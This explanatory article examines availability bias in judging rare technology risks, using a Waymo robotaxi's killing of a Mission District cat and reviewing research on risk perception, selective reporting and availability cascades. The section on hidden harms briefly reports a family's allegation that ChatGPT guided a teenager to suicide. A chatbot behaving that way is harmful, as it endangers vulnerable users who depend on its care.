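# Availability bias in judging rare technology risks

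## What the availability heuristic is and why technology failures trigger it

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances of it come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman named it in *Availability* (1973). They thought it usually serves people well, and they looked for the conditions under which it misleads. Availability bias is the error that results when something other than frequency, such as fame or drama, makes an instance easy to recall. This bias is likely in judgments about technologies that rarely fail, because people remember the story of a failure but almost nothing about uneventful use.

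On October 27, 2025, a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, killed a cat in San Francisco's Mission District. The cat, KitKat, had lived in a corner shop for six years, and neighbours knew him as the Mayor of 16th Street. The car belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo confirmed the death to Mission Local (2025) and said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away after stopping to pick up passengers. Neighbours put up an altar with photographs, candles and flowers. On November 4, Jackie Fielder, who represents the district on the city's Board of Supervisors, urged California to let each county vote on whether driverless cars may operate there. Margarita Lara, who lives around the corner from the shop, told KQED (2025) that she would "absolutely not" vote to allow robotaxis in the neighbourhood.

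Waymo (2025) had counted more than 14 million trips that year by December, but reporters have nothing to write about when a passenger arrives at the right address.

When people judge robotaxis after KitKat's death, the availability heuristic bears only on the part of the judgement that depends on how likely the cars are to do harm. Anyone deciding whether to ride in robotaxis, avoid them or permit them has to estimate that likelihood, although the relevant harms differ. A rider thinks mainly of passengers, while a legislator has to consider everyone in the street. Fielder's case also rested on matters that accident statistics can't settle, including residents' consent and the future of public transport. A person can therefore oppose robotaxis while having an accurate idea of how often they hit something.

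### Failure rate, exposure and base rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the number of uses, trips, miles or hours in which a failure could have happened. If KitKat was the only animal that Waymo cars killed during those 14 million trips, the rate was about 0.07 deaths per million trips. Nobody has shown that he was the only one, and the death of a stray may well go unreported. A hundred deaths would make the rate about 7 per million, or one in 140,000 trips. Whether that is a lot depends on how many animals human drivers kill over the same number of trips.

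News reports often describe a technology's failures without saying how much it was used. Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025) noted that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had received 888 collision reports involving autonomous vehicles since 2014, but it did not give the number of trips or miles. Readers cannot tell from that count whether the cars are dangerous, because 888 collisions in a million miles would be a much higher rate than 888 in a few hundred million.

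The unit of exposure matters too. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, and that its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Those empty miles still endanger cats, cyclists and pedestrians, so for them the better measure is total distance, which Waymo (2026) put at 270 million autonomous miles that same month.

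A base rate is how common an outcome is across a whole class of cases, before considering the particulars of any one case. For somebody about to get into a Waymo car, the class could be all earlier Waymo rides, with their failure rate as the base rate. The class could also be all robotaxi rides or all car journeys, and each choice gives a different base rate. The story of KitKat contains only particulars, so a person who knows only the story has to get a base rate from somewhere else or do without one.

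A rate taken over all rides can be low even if the cars handle one kind of situation badly. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened a federal investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for the setting (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after the cars had entered construction zones, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo paused freeway rides in every market.

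### What Tversky and Kahneman found

Tversky and Kahneman define the availability heuristic as estimating a frequency or probability from how easily examples or associations would come to mind. A person only needs to sense how hard the search would be, without carrying it out, and people are good at sensing this. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's ten studies, 42 people worked on sets of nine letters. For each set, half of them had seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make from the letters in two minutes, and the other half made the words. Across sixteen sets, the average estimate and the average result correlated almost perfectly, at 0.96.

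Repetition strengthens associations in memory. People who use the availability heuristic reason in reverse, inferring from a strong association that something has happened often. Tversky and Kahneman called ease of recall "an ecologically valid clue" to frequency, meaning that in ordinary surroundings common things are easier to recall or imagine than rare ones. A resident who cannot remember a single lift accident in their building, and concludes that the lift is fairly safe, is reasoning sensibly. But other things also affect recall, so they affect any estimate based on it.

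The best-known demonstration uses the letters K, L, N, R and V, each of which is more common in third place than in first in English words of three letters or more. But people can search their memory for words much more easily by first letter (*kitchen*, *kettle*) than by third (*ask*, *baker*). Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each letter appears more often in first or third place, and to estimate the ratio. For most of the letters, 105 people judged first place more common, and the other 47 judged third place more common. The median estimate for every letter was two to one in favour of first place, and paying people for accuracy made no difference. The true ratio for K is about two to one in favour of third place.

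FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists a successful 2016 replication of this result, in which about 2,900 participants again placed the letters at the front too often, by half a standard deviation on average. However, in the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and they chose their five letters from those eight. For most other consonants, the same shortcut would have given the right answer. The experiment shows that the shortcut can fail, but it was not meant to measure how often.

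The letter study also did not measure recall, but a later experiment in the paper did, using famous names. Tversky and Kahneman recorded four lists of 39 names, read out at one name every two seconds. Two lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other two had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. The more famous sex was therefore always the smaller group. The very famous names included Richard Nixon and Elizabeth Taylor, and the less famous ones included William Fulbright and Lana Turner.

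Eighty-six listeners wrote down all the names they could remember. On average, they recalled 12.3 of the 19 very famous names (about 65%) but only 8.4 of the 20 others (42%). Another 99 listeners judged whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. As the heuristic predicts, the group of names that people recalled better was also the one they judged larger, although different people did the two tasks.

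An accident that made the news resembles a famous name, and the ordinary trips resemble the names that listeners forgot, but the comparison has limits. The two groups in the lists differed by only one name, so a listener could pick the wrong group while misjudging the numbers only slightly. Tversky and Kahneman did not ask how much larger the chosen group seemed. With robotaxis, the two groups are a handful of publicised failures and many millions of trips, and the names experiment does not show that people think most trips go wrong. The paper's last study also gives reason not to overstate the bias. Its participants judged how often they had heard certain pairs of personality traits, and Tversky and Kahneman described the judgements as "generally accurate", with a slight but systematic bias towards pairs that seem to belong together, such as *selfish* and *greedy*.

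### Unique events and imagined accidents

Each of these experiments had a right answer that could be found by counting. At the end of the paper, Tversky and Kahneman discussed events that are harder to count because each is in some respects unique, such as a recession, a surgical operation, or a divorce. This discussion is the closest the paper comes to technology accidents, but it includes no experiments, and Tversky and Kahneman presented it as speculation.

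They suggested that people judge such events in one of two ways. The first is to recall similar cases. Their example is a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient might attempt suicide. The clinician should consider all patients like this one and ask how many of them made an attempt. But a suicide attempt is "a dramatic and salient event", so the clinician may think of past patients who attempted suicide and ask whether the present patient resembles them. Nearly all of those patients were severely depressed, so the resemblance looks ominous. The comparison leaves out the many depressed patients who never made an attempt. A person who remembers two robotaxi accidents on busy city streets, and notices that the street outside is similar, makes the same mistake by leaving out the millions of safe trips on busy city streets.

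The other way is to build a scenario, a story that leads from the present to the feared event. If a convincing one comes quickly, the event seems likely. KitKat's owner, Mike Zeidan, did this when he told KQED, "That could have been a child in front." His scenario was reasonable, and less than three months later a Waymo car did strike a child in Santa Monica. But how easily he could imagine it was no evidence of how often it would happen. Tversky and Kahneman added that a compelling scenario tends to keep other scenarios from coming to mind, especially ones that end differently.

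They appealed to the reader's own experience that an accident feels more probable for a while after seeing a car overturned by the road, and that an accidental nuclear war feels more probable after watching a film about one. They also proposed that people dwell on extreme outcomes, whether good ones like winning a sweepstake or bad ones like a plane crash, and that dwelling on an outcome makes it seem more likely than it is.

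Availability can also lower an estimate of risk. Tversky and Kahneman quoted a 1962 monograph by Robert Kates on people who manage land on flood plains. These managers seemed to worry only about losses up to the size of those in recent floods, and they had difficulty imagining a flood worse than any they had seen. Similarly, people who use a new technology that has not yet had a memorable accident may feel safe only because no accident comes to mind.

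### What a vivid failure can change

Vividness and salience help explain why people remember accidents involving machines. Vividness is how concrete, emotional and easily pictured a case is. KitKat, the cat killed in the Mission, had a name and a nickname, and somebody taped his photograph to a tree and pinned a Kit Kat bar above it. Salience is how much a case stands out from what surrounds it. KitKat's death stood out because the car had no human driver. If a person had run over him, the neighbours might have grieved just as much, but a supervisor probably would not have asked for a county vote on human drivers.

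Such a case can change a judgement in more than one way. It can make people overestimate how often robotaxis hit animals or humans. Tversky and Kahneman studied this effect, and later researchers looked for it in people's estimates of how many die of various causes. A failure can also change how much weight the outcome gets in a choice. Somebody may accept that the chance is one in several million and still refuse the ride because the outcome is horrible to think about. Memory experiments cannot explain that refusal. The relevant evidence comes largely from choices in which people read the odds and have nothing to recall. In those choices, people often give small probabilities more weight than their size warrants.

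Lastly, a failure can lead people to blame a wider range of products. In their reporting on KitKat, both Axios and KQED brought up an accident two years earlier involving a different company, Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Another car had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran the person over and then, according to Fortune (2023), drove another 20 feet with the person underneath while trying to pull over. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) stopped Cruise's driverless service in the state three weeks after the accident. Whether the accident reveals anything about Waymo's cars depends on what they have in common with Cruise's, and studies of memory for names or letters don't address that.

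The reactions in the Mission differed in this way. Lara wanted to keep out robotaxis of every make. Zeidan wanted more sensors under the car, to fix the specific fault he believed had killed his cat. Neither of them put a number on the risk, so their answers don't show that they overestimated it.

Someone judging a technology after a failure can work through several questions in order. The first is how the case reached them, since somebody selected it from many others, and the second is how a single story affects memory and belief. The third is which products the failure is evidence about, because this determines which uses to count. They can then use that count to calculate the failure rate and ask how much one more failure should change it, which is sometimes a lot. It makes sense only after that to check how much weight a small probability gets in the decision, using lotteries as a comparison,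 and to compare the technology with whatever they would use instead. Methods for correcting the judgement come last because their value depends on which of these steps went wrong.

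## Trace how the case reached you

For KitKat's death to reach you, somebody had to notice it, somebody had to tell a reporter, an editor had to think it worth a story, and other outlets had to pick the story up. That happened because he was a well-known cat on a busy street. If a robotaxi hit a stray at four in the morning, perhaps nobody would notice.

Selective reporting means that people record, publish and retell failures and successes at different rates. If you judge a technology by the cases you have heard of, you rely on a sample that other people picked, mostly because the cases were interesting.

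### A model of selective reporting

Suppose a technology fails at a rate *f* per use. Let *a* be the chance that you hear of any given failure, and *b* the chance that you hear of any given success. Out of *N* uses you can expect to hear of *Nfa* failures and *N*(1 − *f*)*b* successes. The *N* cancels, which leaves

share of failures among the cases you hear of = *fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*).

If a technology fails once in 100,000 uses, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is one in a million, then ten million uses produce 100 failures, and you hear of 50 of them. You also hear of about ten of the 9,999,900 successes, such as when a friend tells you how much they enjoyed their first ride. So 50 of the about 60 cases you know of, or about 83%, are failures, even though the technology works 99.999% of the time.

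These values are invented, but the same reasoning applies to other values. The odds of failure among the cases you hear of equal the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*. Here *a*/*b* is 500,000, so true odds of 1 to 99,999 become about 5 to 1. If *a* and *b* were equal, the cases you heard of would be a fair sample, however few they were.

In this model, you also can't tell much about the failure rate from an impression of "mostly bad news." If the technology failed ten times as often, at 1 in 10,000, failures would make up 98% of the cases you heard of instead of 83%, and few people would notice the difference. In principle, you could estimate the rate by converting the share to odds and dividing by *a*/*b*, but nobody knows *a* or *b* well enough to do it.

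You can think of *a* as the product of the chances that a story gets past each point where it can drop out. If a failure has a 90% chance of being noticed, then a 90% chance of reaching a reporter, an 80% chance of being published once it has, and an 80% chance of reaching you after publication, *a* is about 0.5. A low chance at any one point is enough to make *a* small. The formula also counts cases, but people hear stories, and one case can produce many. Readers of the KitKat coverage, for instance, read about the 2023 Cruise accident again.

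### Forty-one causes of death

To detect selective reporting, researchers need to compare the reports with a count of the actual events, which official statistics provide for deaths. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared the true number of deaths from 41 causes in the United States, from botulism to heart disease, with people's estimates and with newspaper coverage. Textbooks have cited the study ever since as evidence that the news distorts people's sense of risk.

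In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters compared 106 pairs of causes of death, saying which killed more people and how many times more. The researchers chose the League members as well-informed citizens. The students picked the right cause 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Some mistakes were large. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members thought it killed more.

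Another 74 students estimated yearly deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the others that electrocution killed 1,000. The table compares a few of their average estimates (geometric means, which reduce the effect of extreme answers) with the true figures and the newspaper count.

| Cause of death | True deaths per year | Estimate by students told "50,000" | Estimate by students told "1,000" | Deaths in the newspaper, 184 days |
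|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 | 0 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 | 36 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 3,280 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 | 0 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 | 49 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues found two biases in these estimates. The primary bias is that people overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. The students put botulism far too high and heart disease far too low. The secondary bias is that people judge equally common causes very differently. Tornadoes and lightning killed about the same number of people, but the students thought tornadoes killed five to seven times as many. After allowing for the primary bias, the students still overestimated causes such as tornadoes, floods, homicide and accidents, and underestimated causes such as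 asthma, diabetes, stroke and heart disease, which the paper called "undramatic, quiet killers".

The primary bias can be explained without news coverage. When people have little information, their guesses tend to be closer to the middle of the range than the true values are. The students may also have stayed too close to the figure the researchers gave them, since those who started from 50,000 made higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. The secondary bias, by contrast, could come from selective reporting.

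For the newspaper count, the researchers checked the local daily, the *Eugene Register-Guard*, for alternate months of 1975. Nineteen of the 41 causes never appeared, among them diabetes and breast cancer. The newspaper reported homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide and gave it about 15 times as much space, although homicide was 23% less frequent. A homicide was therefore roughly twelve times as likely as a suicide to be reported. For tornadoes, *a* was close to 1, because the 36 reported deaths may have been all the tornado deaths in the country on those days. Heart disease must have killed about 370,000 Americans over a period of that length, and the newspaper reported 49 of those deaths, or one in 7,600.

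The newspaper count predicted the secondary bias in the students' numerical estimates better than any other single measure. But the estimates were much less distorted than the coverage. If the students had relied on the newspaper alone, they would have judged homicide almost ten times as common as suicide. They judged it only 13% to 26% more common. On a logarithmic scale, their estimates also correlated with the true frequencies at about 0.9, much more closely than the newspaper count did.

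A correlation leaves other explanations open as well. People might remember tornadoes because they are terrifying, and editors might cover them for the same reason, without the coverage having much effect on anyone's estimates. Lichtenstein and colleagues also suggested that students know too few people who have died of the diseases of old age and too many who have died in car accidents.

Just telling people about selective reporting did not help. In a further experiment, 30 students read that publicity and memorable details lead to overestimates, and were told not to let either sway them. They judged the pairs no better than students who had not read this. In a follow-up, students tried to improve 19 earlier answers that were badly wrong. Those who had read about the likely sources of error improved 53.8% of the answers, compared with 52.4% for those who had not.

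Later counts show the same imbalance in coverage. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, quotes a companion article by Combs and Slovic (1979), who found that newspapers under-reported all forms of disease and over-reported violent and often catastrophic deaths. In a US count by Ritchie and Roser, cited in *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, heart disease causes about a third of deaths but gets 2–3% of the coverage of causes of death, while violent deaths are fewer than 3% of deaths but get more than two thirds of the coverage. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* ranked underlying causes, such as tobacco and poor diet, by deaths and by mentions in American media, and found almost no correlation between the two rankings (−0.02). Tobacco, which accounted for nearly 16% of deaths in 2017, received the least attention.

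### Whether people's estimates follow the news

Researchers have firmly established that the news gives a distorted picture of death, but for a long time few checked whether people believe that picture. In 2005 Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, pointed out that psychologists had used the availability heuristic to explain the 1978 results after the fact, without testing predictions derived from it. They gave the same 106 pairs to 45 students in Berlin, with German death statistics as the standard, and compared the students' choices with the predictions of four rules.

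Under one rule, people recall deaths among their own family, friends and acquaintances, and choose the cause with more of them. If a separate group had recalled 30 deaths from one cause and 10 from another, this rule would predict that about 75% of people choose the first. Under another rule, people choose the cause that is more familiar from print. The researchers measured this familiarity by counting mentions in a German archive of 1.2 billion words. A third rule assumes people keep a fairly accurate tally of how often things happen, but some noise pulls their estimates towards the average. Under the last, people judge only by category, so any disease seems more common than any accident.

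The students chose correctly 71% of the time, much as the Americans had. The rules based on one's own circle and on a noisy tally predicted their choices best. A rule based on mentions in print predicted less well, both here and for a set of infectious diseases, although it did best for a set of ten cancers. The study could not distinguish the first two rules, because the deaths people recalled from their own circles tracked the national figures quite closely (a rank correlation of 0.77). It matters which is right, because only the rule based on one's circle is a form of the availability heuristic, but under either one newspaper coverage contributes little to people's judgments.

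Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, ran a similar comparison in Switzerland and asked directly about the media. Participants counted the cases of each cause that they could recall from news, films and novels, and from their own social circle. Cases in their circle predicted their judgements best overall, and encounters in the media "played a negligible role". Participants also said how much public money they would spend to save one person from each cause, and which of two causes carried the higher risk of dying. Dread, the fear of risks that feel uncontrollable or catastrophic, mattered more in those answers than in estimates of frequency, so a person may know that something is rare and still want more money spent on preventing it.

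Pachur later applied the same analysis to the American, German and Swiss data. The 1978 conclusion about dramatic causes had come from looking at which causes lay above and below a fitted curve, without a statistical test. Pachur ranked the causes in each country from 0 to 1 by actual deaths, media coverage and people's estimates. He measured media distortion by subtracting a cause's rank for deaths from its rank for coverage, so a cause at 0.3 for deaths and 0.7 for coverage had a distortion of +0.4. He measured distortion in people's estimates the same way. He then asked whether dramatic causes had larger distortions than undramatic ones. He used the 1978 and 1979 articles to classify 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, and as a check he had 250 Americans rate how dramatic each cause was.

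The results are Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if drama makes a difference than if it doesn't. A factor of 10 favours a difference as strongly as a factor of 0.1 favours no difference. Pachur treats anything between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

| Data | Coverage, by category | Coverage, by rating | Estimates, by category | Estimates, by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
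| United States, 1978 | 747 | 28,120 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 1.9 | 62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 15,941 | 19,907 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| All three | 2,430 | 210,914 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Coverage favoured dramatic deaths in all three countries, although for Germany the evidence is strong only with the ratings. People's estimates leaned the same way only in the American data, where the evidence was moderate. The German and Swiss data pointed to no difference. Across all three datasets, dramatic causes ranked about 26 points higher in coverage than undramatic ones on a 100-point scale, after allowing for how many people each cause killed. In people's estimates the gap was 3 points, with a plausible range from −3 to 9.

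The number of deaths people could recall from their own circles predicted their estimates, with a Bayes factor of 120 across the three datasets, while the factor for media coverage was 0.17. Pachur infers that people consider where an example came from and give less weight to examples they know only from the news. That would often be wise, because rankings based on people's own circles were somewhat closer to the real ones than rankings based on coverage.

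This is good evidence against the simple claim that people overestimate whatever makes the headlines, but it is weaker than the Bayes factors suggest. It comes from three datasets, two of which Pachur had helped to collect. When he added eight more that had estimates but no measure of coverage, the overall factors were 0.40 and 0.67, which are inconclusive. The effect of the drama ratings on estimates was then small but positive, and its plausible range no longer included zero. The university's announcement, *People don’t overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (TUM, 2024), said the further studies confirmed the conclusion, which is more than the appendix supports.

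Ranking also discards information about size. Someone who thinks tornadoes kill 600 people a year instead of 90 can still rank them correctly if they also overestimate the neighbouring causes. Such a bias could matter a great deal to a person deciding whether a technology is safe enough, because that decision depends on the size of the number. The analysis also used averages over participants, although the German and Swiss studies had reached similar conclusions using individual data.

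The study dealt with frequency and did not examine fear. Pachur allows that the news may still affect how worried people are and what they want governments to do. In TUM's announcement, he rejected only the belief that distorted reporting "necessarily leads to a distortion in risk perception".

None of the 41 causes involved a new technology, either. Most adults know somebody who has had a stroke or a car accident, so they can compare the news with the experience of people they know. Very few know anybody whom a robotaxi has injured, so they may rely on the news, although none of these studies tested that. Friends' safe rides would not help you much in judging how rare a failure is. If your friends had taken 10,000 rides between them, the chance that none of them had seen a failure would be 90% if the cars failed once in 100,000 rides, and 99% if they failed once in a million.

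### Availability cascades

In the model, each person hears about cases separately. In practice, people also hear each other's reactions. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe what they call an availability cascade, in which talk about a danger makes the danger seem more plausible, which produces more talk.

The process usually begins with a striking event and a few people who voice alarm. Others know little about the danger and have no easy way to check, so they take the alarm as evidence. Some people have doubts but keep quiet or feign worry for fear of seeming callous or stupid. Each additional voice, sincere or not, makes the danger easier to call to mind and more believable to the next listener. Officials face the same pressure and may introduce rules they privately consider unnecessary. Activists, companies or politicians who understand the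 process can set it off on purpose, and Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs.

Suppose two neighbours say that a waste dump is dangerous. A third doubts it but agrees aloud to avoid criticism. A fourth hears all three call it dangerous and becomes worried, though she would have stayed calm if she had known what the third really thought. She believes she has heard three independent opinions, but she has heard two at most, and only one if the second neighbour was repeating the first.

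One of the article's main cases is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer and improve their looks. Alar contains a small amount of UDMH, and in early 1989 half-finished tests by the manufacturer, Uniroyal, showed more tumours in rodents given high doses of UDMH. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated from these results that about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The group had planned its campaign so that consumers would see or hear the message repeatedly, in many outlets, within a short time.

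Shops took apples off the shelves and schools stopped serving them. One caller asked whether it was safer to pour apple juice down the kitchen sink or take it to a toxic waste dump. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the evidence and estimated the risk at one in 111,000, but by then demand had collapsed. Apple growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States before the end of the year. The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the figure that had started the alarm.

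Not everyone accepts this reading. Kuran and Sunstein mention in a footnote that David Rall and Philip Landrigan, writing in the *Washington Post* in 1998, defended the science behind the Alar episode as solid. Kuran and Sunstein themselves call even the EPA's lowest figure "doubtless a nontrivial risk". If that figure is right, the campaign exaggerated a real danger, and parents who wanted Alar off the market were not being foolish, though throwing away apple juice was an overreaction.

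A true warning can spread in the same way as a false one, through people who trust each other and people who would rather not object. Kuran and Sunstein agree that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They also say they chose their examples to illustrate regulation driven by cascades instead of sound evidence, and they admit to exploiting the reader's own availability heuristic. Their cases therefore show how a false alarm can grow, but not what proportion of alarms are false. Finding a cascade behind a story is a reason to look for the original evidence, but it doesn't show whether that evidence is any good.

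The German and Swiss results raise doubts about part of the theory. If people discount what they hear in the media when they estimate frequencies, alarm should spread less easily from one person's beliefs to another's than Kuran and Sunstein suppose. Social pressure could still have an effect. A politician who privately thinks a risk is tiny may vote to regulate it because of that pressure, and a survey of private estimates would not detect this.

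Kuran and Sunstein don't count a strong public reaction as a cascade when many people see the same event and independently conclude that it is dangerous. In the Mission, a neighbour who saw the car pull away and run over KitKat would be an independent source, but a neighbour who became worried on seeing the altar would not, nor would a second newspaper that repeated the first one's account. Tracing a story to its sources shows how many people observed something themselves, which is often fewer than the coverage suggests.

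### Harms that stay hidden

Selective reporting can also make a technology look safer than it is. When few of its failures become public, *a* is small, and each public case stands for many others. You can roughly estimate the total number of failures by dividing the number you hear of by *a*. One reported failure suggests about two in total if *a* is 0.5, but about a thousand if *a* is one in a thousand. A single case is too few for a firm estimate, but the example shows how much the estimated total depends on how often failures of this kind become public.

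Collisions on city streets are hard to hide, and crash-reporting rules require driverless car companies to disclose many that no journalist hears about. Chatbot conversations are private, so if one goes badly, the user may tell nobody and the family may never read it. In one case that did become public, a teenager died by suicide, and his family alleges that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, guided him to take his own life. A reader who knew only this case could not tell whether many users or hardly any talk to the chatbot about suicide.

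OpenAI has access to the conversations, and its October 2025 report *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The report gave no total number of users, but the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put weekly users at more than 800 million, which makes about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare, and they are as a proportion of users, but there are far more of them than the cases in the news would suggest.

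The figure could be too high or too low. OpenAI said that its system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and compared this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the system wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who were not at risk, these false alarms alone would account for 0.1% of users, or two thirds of the reported total. The system will also miss people who hide what they are thinking. The same people may be counted in more than one week, so multiplying the weekly number by 52 would not give a yearly one.

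More importantly, the 1.2 million are people who may be in danger, and OpenAI does not say in the disclosure that ChatGPT put them there. Among 800 million people, some will be thinking about suicide in any week, whatever software they use. The chatbot fails them when it responds badly, and OpenAI does not disclose how many times that happens. It does report that on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI picked those conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The remaining 9% therefore does not imply that over 100,000 of the 1.2 million receive a bad answer each week.

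## See what a single story does to memory and belief

After hearing how KitKat died, a person may believe robotaxis are more dangerous than they previously thought. Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations for this kind of change.

The simplest explanation is that people search their memory for accidents, and the more they find, the more common they judge accidents to be. Or they may count nothing and judge frequency by how quickly an accident comes to mind. The story may also upset them, so that they treat their alarm as evidence of danger. The last explanation is that the question they are answering affects what they recall. "Could a robotaxi run something over?" matches KitKat's death much better than it matches a quiet ride home, so they recall the death.

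In ordinary life, an upsetting accident is also easy to recall and a good match for questions about accidents. To separate these three properties, an experiment has to change one and hold the others constant.

| Explanation | What raises the estimate | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Number recalled | Finding more accidents in memory | Make people recall more cases while recall feels harder |
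| Felt ease | Recall that feels effortless | Give people another reason why recall felt easy |
| Emotional reaction | Alarm at the outcome | Change what is at stake and keep the cases the same |
| Similarity | A question that resembles the stored case | Change the question, or the other memories that compete with the case |

### Six examples or twelve

Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with famous names doesn't show whether listeners judged by how many names they recalled or by how easily the names came to mind. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) pointed out this ambiguity in *Ease of Retrieval as Information* and designed a task in which number and ease would lead to opposite judgments.

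In one study, 40 women at a German university described either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, or six or twelve when they had behaved unassertively. Earlier trials had shown that most people could easily produce eight or nine examples but struggled to get past ten. The women then rated their own assertiveness on ten-point scales. Those who described twelve assertive occasions rated themselves less assertive on average (5.2) than those who described six (6.3), the opposite of what we would expect if people judged by the number of examples. Those who described twelve unassertive occasions rated themselves more assertive (6.2) than those who described six (5.2). Apparently the women asked for twelve reasoned that if examples were so hard to find, they couldn't be that sort of person.

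The result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students reached it. That experiment also tested a rival explanation, that people run out of good examples and pad the list with weak ones. Independent judges found that the last two examples on the long lists were at least as extreme as the last two on the short lists.

In a third experiment, 78 women did the same task while listening to meditation music. Schwarz and colleagues told some that the music helped people remember assertive behaviour, and others that it helped people remember unassertive behaviour. Some of the women could therefore attribute the ease or difficulty of the task to the music. The table gives average self-ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where higher means more assertive.

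| Examples recalled | Music did not explain the ease or difficulty | Music explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 assertive | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| 12 assertive | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 6 unassertive | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 12 unassertive | 4.4 | 4.0 |

Women who could not attribute the ease or difficulty of recall to the music judged by how easily examples came to mind, as in the earlier experiments, but for those who could, the pattern reversed and twelve examples counted for more than six. However, each figure in the table is the average of only nine or ten people, and the women in this experiment did not find twelve examples reliably harder to recall than six. The result also conflicts with four studies by Menon and Raghubir (2003), in which felt ease kept affecting judgements even after people had been given grounds to disregard it.

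Self-ratings differ from estimates of how often something happens. *The availability heuristic revisited* describes an experiment that asked for frequency estimates. Participants gave the lowest estimates when they believed something irrelevant had helped them remember, and the highest when they believed it had hindered them. This fits the theory, but there were only 28 participants.

Under this theory, someone who has to name one robotaxi accident will find it easy and may conclude that accidents are common, while someone who has to name twelve will probably get stuck after three or four and may conclude that they are rare, despite having thought of more accidents.

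### Whether the ease effect holds up

*Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) combined 263 of the later studies that compared requests for few examples with requests for many. In the studies that followed the original design most directly, the average correlation between the number of examples requested and the judgement was 0.25, in the direction that felt ease predicts. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and three methods of correcting for this put the correlation at 0.10, 0.16 and 0.19. In studies that also measured felt ease, it explained only about half of the effect. The rest must have some other cause, but not the number of examples recalled, which pushes judgements the opposite way.

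Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a later and more critical reanalysis, found that seven data points from groups of fewer than ten people strongly influenced the corrected estimates. Six of them came from a single dissertation on children. With studies weighted by size, the corrected effect was practically zero. A new analysis of 128 published tests gave the same result. Although 83% of those tests had found a significant effect, the pattern of their results suggested that only about 8% would have if researchers had published every test they ran.

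The larger replications also cast doubt on the ease-of-retrieval effect. Yeager and colleagues (2019) repeated the assertiveness study with 1,323 people from a representative national sample. Of the twelve experiments they tried to replicate, it was the only one that failed to replicate. According to Replication Index, a preregistered replication in 2021, reported in Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer's *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, also failed. In their footnotes, Weingarten and Hutchinson report that a simpler average that gives large samples more weight is 0.14 instead of 0.25, mainly because of data from Yeager's project.

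More recently, *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* (Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, 2025) reported two preregistered experiments with 392 people. In one, participants saw invented brands next to pleasant and unpleasant words, recalled either one word or four for each brand, and then rated the brands. Recalling four felt harder, as intended, but did not change the ratings. The words did have a stronger effect on people who happened to find recall easy, but ease may not have caused this. For instance, people who had paid more attention could have both remembered better and formed firmer opinions.

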